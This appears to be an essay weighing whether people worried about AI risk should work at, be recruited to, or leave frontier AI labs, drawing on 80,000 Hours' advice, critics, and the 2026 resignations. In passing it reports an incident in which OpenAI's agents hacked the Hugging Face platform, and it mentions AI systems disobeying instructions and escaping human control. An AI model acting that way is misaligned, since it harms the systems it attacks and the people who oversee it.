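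Critics can also object that a small chance of an enormous harm is not a small harm. In expectation, the average researcher in the worked example causes 13,000 deaths through haste and saves 80,000 lives through research. Hardly anyone would kill 13,000 people to save 80,000, but many would accept a minute increase in risk in exchange for a larger reduction, since the increase will most likely kill nobody. Both descriptions fit the same job, and the choice between them strongly affects whether it seems permissible. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours adds, with less confidence than in its main arguments, that if things can go extremely wrong in more ways than they can go extremely well, people will tend to underestimate the harm relative to the good.

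### Learning safety by building AI

People disagree most about the pretraining engineer. In 80,000 Hours' survey, Expert 1 thinks someone early in their career should probably take such a job if it suits them, because the skills they gain are likely to do more good than their small contribution does harm. Expert 4 is in favour if the person keeps friends who worry about AI risk and keeps reading about it. Expert 6 advises against work on the main obstacles to general AI if the only benefit is to the person's learning or career.

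Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is much more firmly against it. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, he says it's reasonable to do safety work at a lab if you have checked that the work is genuine and won't end up advancing capabilities. He calls it "indefensible and insane" for someone who shares his fears to build frontier systems at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to gain career capital or influence. He estimates that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people advance the frontier in dangerous ways, and says almost any other AI company would teach similar skills while adding far less to the danger. He was open to jobs at Anthropic for people who investigate it themselves and would quit immediately if asked to do something harmful.

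Mowshowitz is criticizing 80,000 Hours' advice on lab jobs, but his reasons overlap with the 2017 article's. He argues that there are better alternatives and that the work changes the person who does it. He thinks few people leave such a company after three years with the outlook they arrived with, and he says "I don't think you should trust yourself" even about someone with good intentions. Wiblin, who interviewed him, replied that other people whose advice 80,000 Hours normally finds sound think it's insane not to take almost any role at a lab. Mowshowitz considers himself a moderate, and his position is more moderate than that of *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, which rejects every lab job.

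The worked example shows how much the engineer's plan depends on what happens later. At 0.00017 points of added risk a year, two years of average capabilities work add about 0.00033. If the skills gained then make the engineer's safety work 50% more effective, they cut the risk by an extra 0.0005 points a year. Over ten years of safety work, the good is 15 times the harm, but over three years it's only 4.5 times. If there is also only a one-in-three chance that the engineer makes the switch, the ratio falls to 1.5, and an engineer with twice the average influence on AI progress would do more harm than good. Mowshowitz's doubts about staying the same person are a reason to question that chance of switching. In every version, the harm comes before the good.

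In a footnote to its review of lab jobs, 80,000 Hours considers whether someone may take a role that is "a bit harmful for a while" in order to do more good over a career. It quotes Expert 8's argument that one more person hardly speeds up AI. 80,000 Hours is wary of such arguments because people can use them to justify unethical actions, and it recommends trying hard to build career capital elsewhere. But it also thinks it is "too extreme and dogmatic" to say that nobody may ever cause harm as part of a plan to do more good. It links to the 2017 article and says that it has no final guidance.

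The footnote doesn't apply the checklist. An engineer who applied it would struggle to meet its requirement of high confidence, because the good depends on a career change that hasn't happened. The review's main text is stricter about harm that replaceability seems to excuse, and says there is a strong common-sense moral case against doing work you believe is harmful overall, even if someone else would do it anyway.

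### Spreading capabilities

Expert 5 instead distinguishes between keeping advances secret and spreading them. Expert 5 thinks that, since nobody has a plan to stop general AI from destroying the world, it is unacceptable "consequentialistically, deontologically, or as a human being" to publish capabilities advances, release models openly or make the field look exciting and profitable. In Expert 5's view, people who want to work in AI should find a company that doesn't push the frontier and keeps its research closed, and they shouldn't work if they can't make sure their work isn't contributing to humanity's destruction.

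This standard counts against the salesperson, since strong sales make AI companies look profitable. It also counts against alignment researchers who publish techniques that make models more capable. Expert 5 warns against "paper-thin excuses" about a project's distant relevance to alignment. A security engineer does best by this standard, because stopping theft keeps advances from spreading.

Expert 5 doesn't mention the 2017 test or give a ratio at which the answer would change. But the appeal to three kinds of reason at once resembles the article's argument from moral uncertainty. If an act is wrong on every view you take seriously, you don't need to decide between the views. The consequentialist part is weak because other experts in the same survey dispute how much harm one person's capabilities work does.

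### Carlsmith's decision

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepted most of the critics' premises and took a lab job anyway. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work. Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document that sets out how it should behave.

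Carlsmith puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thinks Anthropic could play an important part in such a disaster, and that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk". He doesn't think the ordinary benefits of advanced AI currently justify building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He thinks the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway. He would like the world to stop anyone from building it until we understand much better how to do so safely.

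In his case for taking the job, Carlsmith says, without much confidence, that he thinks Anthropic does more good than harm. He doesn't consider this decisive, because a person can do good work at a harmful institution. He argues that by default you should expect to strengthen whatever your employer is doing, so if your employer is harmful, you should expect your work to be harmful too. He says the effects of your own work can outweigh that, but you have to check case by case and allow for bias.

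He then treats whether the job is permissible as a separate question, much as the 2017 test does, though he doesn't use the test. He offers no full argument on permissibility, relying instead on a "reasonably strong intuition" that some people he knows are right to work at AI companies. His examples are Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic.

That intuition has some force, since any principle that condemned every safety researcher at a lab would need a good defence. But intuitions about people you know and respect, some of whom will soon be your colleagues, are weak evidence on this point. Carlsmith also concedes that most of the risk of AI turning against people may come from systems that disobey their instructions, which better instructions wouldn't fix. If so, his job does less good than it appears to, which leaves less to weigh against the lack of consent.

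In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a commenter asked why Carlsmith was willing to accept shares in the company, since he could lose huge sums if he judged further training to be unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to take the shares for now and keep reconsidering, partly so that he could donate and partly for his own security and family. Another Anthropic employee replied that shares affect their judgement much less than their social surroundings and a prestigious job do. That may be true, but it makes the problem worse, because it is easier to give away shares than to leave one's colleagues.

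### Is this an emergency?

In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026). If he is right, "emergency" is a natural word for the situation.

Todd and MacAskill call their 100-to-1 exception an "emergency", but danger alone isn't enough to meet it, because the exception depends on how far the good exceeds the harm. If catastrophe is twice as likely as you thought, safety work may prevent twice as much harm, but speeding up AI may also cause twice as much, and the ratio stays the same. A catastrophe that is close can even weaken the case for a job, because the pretraining engineer has fewer years to use the new skills.

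Defenders of lab jobs think the emergency is a reason for careful people to reach the frontier before reckless ones do. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, gave commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as reasons companies keep building AI. Critics think the same emergency is a reason not to help any company go faster.

A participant in Samin's thread puts numbers on the defenders' argument. Suppose the chance of doom is 15% if Anthropic builds general AI and 30% if another company does. Helping Anthropic build it first then seems to halve the risk. The reply is that the risk is halved only if the other company then stops. If the other company builds its own system anyway, and the two risks are independent, the combined risk is about 40%, which is higher than the 30% from the other company alone. On these figures, Anthropic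 building first reduces the risk only if the other company is less than about 59% likely to carry on.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. People could plausibly justify both joining the project and bombing Japan as ways to prevent something worse. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he suggests following rules that would also limit the damage if you turned out to be wrong about the emergency. His advice fits the 2017 article's warning about people who did harm for a greater good. It also favours jobs that would be useful with or without a race, which describes security and alignment work better than pretraining.

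In *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that neither people who work with the labs nor people who campaign against them are currently crossing a moral line. He suggests that you shouldn't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the rule has broken down so badly that following it would just let opponents who ignore it win. He thinks any rule against supporting an AI company has already broken down, because there are so many of them with so much money behind them. But he notices that his principle would also let someone become a concentration camp guard in order to be 10% less brutal than the others. MacAskill's trolley comparison has the same problem, because it too depends only on whether you do less harm than your replacement. Schindler is a better model than the guard because he sabotaged the work and saved the people it threatened.

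*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that working for a dangerous company breaks a moral rule only if the worker believes the company is likely to cause great harm. An engineer who thinks the risk is nonsense would be mistaken but wouldn't be breaking the rule. The rule would apply to people like Carlsmith and Hubinger, who join or stay because they take the danger seriously. It would also give everyone else at the lab a reason not to look into the danger too closely, unless they have a duty to find out what their work might do.

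## Should such jobs be advertised, and should people in them leave?

Todd and MacAskill wrote their test for people deciding about their own jobs. But 80,000 Hours also runs a job board, a public list of vacancies it considers promising for doing good, which has long included jobs at AI labs. An adviser who advertises a harmful job may send many people into it, some of whom will know far less about the employer than the adviser does.

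### The job board

An early critic of the job board on the Effective Altruism Forum cited the 2017 article against the charity's own listings. The critic accepted that it might sometimes be right to take a harmful job to do more good, but thought it wrong to send other people to one without telling them. 80,000 Hours listed some jobs because they did good directly and others because they built career capital, and readers couldn't tell which were which. In a Twitter poll with 140 votes, 55% of voters hadn't known this and thought it was important. The poll reached people who already followed effective altruism, so the job board's wider audience was probably no better informed.

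Someone who joins a lab to learn should plan to move on, while someone who thinks the job itself does good will try to help the company succeed. 80,000 Hours also argued that a reader might improve a harmful organisation from the inside. The critic answered that no employer puts this in the job description, and that many readers arrive from a search engine, know little about the dispute, and would probably just do the work they were given.

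80,000 Hours replied that it couldn't score each job separately for impact and career capital, because almost every job offers some of both. It rewrote its answers to common questions and planned to highlight the employers it thought most promising. By September 2023 the critic considered the problem mostly solved, but looked at the board again in August 2026 and judged it misleading once more.

In 2024 a second critic published a complaint they had first sent privately to 80,000 Hours nine months earlier. The complaint was about listings such as IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours had removed one software engineering job that looked closer to capabilities work than it had in the original advertisement, but kept listing similar jobs.

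This critic also thought safety research at labs was harmful overall, because a lab can use its safety team to attract idealistic engineers and to argue against stricter regulation, even if the team can't keep up with the models. A commenter replied that safety researchers with little power could still learn what the lab was doing, influence colleagues over lunch, and blow the whistle if the lab behaved recklessly. The critic agreed that whistleblowing could make these jobs worthwhile, but asked when the researchers would start if they hadn't already.

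Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the first version of the charity's review of lab jobs, rejected the claim that safety research at labs was harmful overall. He said a lab job, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers, and that this was the main reason for listing such jobs. The charity took a stricter position when it rewrote the review in August 2024.

In July 2024 a forum user called Raemon asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI jobs altogether. Raemon cited the company's broken promise of computing power, the agreements that kept former staff from criticising it, and former board member Helen Toner's statement that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had given the board false information about safety processes.

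Raemon accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but thought this took unusual skill and detailed knowledge of the company, and that a public job board can't select for either. This objection applies even if the job passes the 2017 test, because a job could be right for the few people who can resist pressure from their managers and still be a bad one to advertise to thousands of strangers.

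Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, agreed that OpenAI had behaved badly and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritize preventing a catastrophe. But he didn't regard a listing as an endorsement, and 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the company's vacancies. He thought the security jobs were worth listing whether or not OpenAI could be trusted, because even a reckless company wants to stop competitors from getting its models, and the world is safer if it succeeds.

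The safety research jobs were harder to defend. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that one "alignment" vacancy was really capabilities work with a token mention of safety, and asked what evidence would persuade 80,000 Hours to drop it. Barnes relied largely on OpenAI's descriptions of its teams, which he didn't expect to be outright lies. He said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if its stated goal moved away from safety.

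These are reasonable tests, but someone hired in the meantime would discover the problem only after taking the job. The tests could also miss what went wrong with OpenAI's superalignment team, which had a suitable goal but reportedly didn't get the computing power it needed. Barnes acknowledged that other teams might be short of resources too.

Another commenter questioned whether anyone would do good work at OpenAI only because 80,000 Hours had listed the job. Anyone qualified for OpenAI's safety work has probably already heard of the company, so the listing might matter most to hesitant readers, who would take it as a sign of approval. 80,000 Hours rewrote its disclaimers in response. Its listings for jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already linked to its review of lab jobs. Some commenters also wanted it to distinguish employers it supported from those where only a particular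 job looked useful.

The dispute resumed in 2025, when 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel with a film about the *AI 2027* forecast. One viewer followed the links from the film to the job board and found that three of the top five vacancies were at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The review of lab jobs was much harder to find. The viewer suggested putting such jobs in a separate category, or asking people to fill in a short questionnaire first, as some brokers do before selling risky investments.

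Another commenter accused the charity of advertising capabilities and lobbying jobs. Barnes replied that its policy was not to list capabilities jobs at frontier companies, and asked which listings the commenter meant. Anyone could check part of this dispute by reading the listings, but the two also disagreed about what counts as safety work. The commenter thought nobody could reliably align superintelligence, and that all safety research at the labs was therefore a cover for building it.

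Barnes also described two limits that are stricter than the 2017 test. 80,000 Hours wouldn't list a harmful job in the hope that a reader would do less harm in it than the next candidate, because he thought that too morally fraught to suggest to a stranger. It also wouldn't list a job that does good only if the person does it badly, which would rule out Schindler's munitions factory. Both limits make sense for a public list because Barnes can't judge every visitor's resolve, even though someone considering their own career may have reason to trust theirs.

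In September 2026, 80,000 Hours still ended its review by directing readers who had weighed the arguments to a list of vacancies at frontier AI companies. But someone who starts from the job board may see the vacancies without ever reading the review.

### Conflicts of interest

Readers who can't assess a lab themselves have to rely on the adviser's judgement, so the adviser's independence matters. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. Other critics say money might reinforce those ties, because some of the people effective altruism encouraged to work on AI safety joined labs, became rich from their shares, and now donate to the movement's organisations, including some that evaluate the labs.

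80,000 Hours discloses one such connection in a footnote to its review, where it links to an article by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky co-founded the charity's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when Carlsmith worked there. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The footnote doesn't mention that Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, although the charity discussed this openly when it interviewed him.

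These connections don't show that the advice is wrong. 80,000 Hours made its advice on lab jobs stricter in 2024, which is the opposite of what a lab would want from a friendly adviser. However, the cuts Barnes announced that summer applied to OpenAI, and the charity's closest connection is to Anthropic. OpenAI's conduct is enough to explain the difference, but an outsider can't rule out the connection to Anthropic as the reason. The 2017 article's warning about people who stand to gain from a harmful choice also applies to a charity whose funding is connected to the companies it reviews.

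### How a job can bias the person doing it

People are likely to misjudge how much good their own job does, even before they have colleagues to influence them. Suppose jobs of a certain kind typically do as much good as harm, a benefit-to-harm ratio of 1, and someone estimates that one of them has a ratio of 100. If errors in such estimates vary as much as the jobs themselves do, the best guess is 10, which is halfway between 1 and 100 on a multiplicative scale. For the corrected estimate to be 100, the first estimate would have to be 10,000. This correction for regression to the mean makes the article's threshold much harder to meet than it looks.

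Asking several people helps if their errors are independent, because the errors partly cancel out. It helps much less if they all work at the same lab. 80,000 Hours says most staff will be honest about the good they think the company does, but warns that they work there partly because they believe in its decisions. Ten of them may therefore all make the same mistake. Former employees who resigned in protest are also a selected group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

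Value drift can make this worse. The charity doesn't expect many people to reverse their views completely, since the leading labs are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. But a much smaller change can make a harmful job look beneficial. If a job does half as much good as harm, an employee who comes to think the good is twice as large as it is, and the harm half as large, will believe the job does twice as much good as harm.

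Colleagues may also change someone's mind with good arguments, and it can be hard for that person to tell whether that is what happened. It helps to check whether the same arguments persuade well-informed people whose salaries don't depend on the lab.

Pay gives people a reason not to look too closely at their work. Labs pay part of it in shares that employees receive only if they stay long enough, which often gives them a reason to wait a few more months before leaving. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Kokotajlo had earlier put about 85% of his family's net worth at risk so that he could criticise OpenAI. Both men left anyway, but nobody knows how many others wanted to leave and didn't.

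80,000 Hours' main advice to people in these jobs is to stay in close contact with people outside the company who worry about AI risk, and to avoid a situation where everyone they talk to earns more if the company succeeds. It also advises them to keep enough savings to quit and to ask themselves regularly whether they still could. It tells them to watch for changes in their role, because it has heard of labs encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try for other positions. It considers costly actions, such as large spending on safety, better evidence of a company's intentions than statements by managers.

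Outside friends probably help most, because they can notice changes that the employee can't. The charity also says lab jobs suit people who are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure, but people can easily overestimate this trait in themselves. It would be safer to list what would make you leave before you start, and give the list to a friend. The list could include Barnes's tests for a safety team. Someone who agreed in advance to leave if the team published nothing useful for a year would find it harder to make excuses for the team if that happened.

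### The alternatives outside the labs

One of the article's main reasons for avoiding harmful jobs is that better alternatives exist, and people worried about AI now have many more of them. 80,000 Hours lists government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, think tanks such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and university research groups. It also lists nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Someone who mainly wants engineering experience can get it at a company that builds useful AI products without advancing the most powerful systems.

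But the labs have more resources, and how much this matters depends on how much harm the lab job does. In the first version of the earlier worked example, an average safety researcher did six units of good for every unit of harm, a net of five. A researcher who did no harm outside the labs would need to be 83% as productive to match this. For a security engineer who did 60 units of good for every unit of harm, the figure is 98%. Security engineers have the least harm to avoid by leaving and also the weakest alternatives, since it is hard to protect a lab's models from theft without working for the lab.

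The alternatives also depend on what other people choose. The viewer who complained about the job board in 2025, an academic who had written a report on trustworthy AI with OpenAI staff, argued that 80,000 Hours had weakened university research on AI safety and governance by encouraging people to join labs. The academic said that the most ethically motivated people no longer accepted academic pay and insecurity, and that funders had lost interest because the exciting work seemed to be happening inside the companies. If this is right, the shortage of good outside jobs is partly a result of the advice, and someone who takes an outside job makes it a little easier for the next person to do the same.

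### The departures of 2026

Coxon quit Anthropic after three years. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw the posts explaining his decision. He accused AI labs of gambling with people's lives. He told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

His resignation prompted Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier, to explain his own departure sooner than he had planned. Benton doesn't single out Anthropic, but he thinks luck is part of the reason it has avoided an incident as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Josh Engels left Google for independent safety research at around the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

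Hubinger gave the best-known reply from someone who stayed. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Hubinger called Coxon correct, so the two largely agree about the danger but disagree about what to do. Someone who thinks, as Hubinger does, that the lab has no plan could leave for that reason or stay because writing one is the most useful work available. Marks, the other Anthropic team leader who spoke publicly, gave a reason for the companies to keep building, which isn't by itself a reason for any one employee to stay.

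A month later Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, appealed directly to lab employees in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argues that safety work inside the labs isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that each company, or the United States or China, must get to advanced AI before a less moral competitor does, because he thinks none of them is ready to build it safely.

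Bengio says he isn't judging those who stay and admits that there are "real reasons to continue", above all the information and resources that insiders have. He also says that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that the danger was remote and that someone else would find a solution. His account shows how a researcher can talk himself out of a worry, but it doesn't show that today's safety staff are making the same mistake.

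Bengio has an interest of his own, since he is recruiting. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. The money also strengthens his case, because LawZero could use it to hire some of the people he asks to leave.

Coxon, Benton and Bengio don't appear to cite the 2017 article. Their reasoning overlaps with it most on the pressures that distort judgement. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who felt resigned to the race and focused on making their own work as safe as they could, even though they thought everything might spiral out of control. That attitude resembles the argument from replaceability, since it treats the race as certain to happen whatever any one employee does.

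That may be nearly true of one employee, and Halberstadt's worry about a careless replacement then counts in favour of staying. But Bengio is addressing thousands of people at once, and a lab couldn't easily replace them all. A large enough group can change what a lab does. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Altman, in autumn 2023, employees threatened to leave together and he returned. But that group's aim was to get him back. The superalignment researchers who left in spring 2024, a smaller group that wanted more support for safety, had no such success.

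One person's resignation can still inform the public. Coxon's warning reached so many people partly because he had worked at Anthropic for three years, so his example also supports the view that time inside a lab can be useful. But an employee who keeps postponing such a warning until they have more influence may never give it.

The case for staying also changes over time. A pretraining engineer who joined to learn skills for safety work will probably learn less in the fourth year than in the first, but may speed up AI just as much, or more as they get better at the job. This is less of a problem for a safety researcher, because the good comes from the work itself. A safety researcher has reason to leave if the lab ignores the research, if the research mostly helps sell the next model, or if someone outside the lab would make better use of it.
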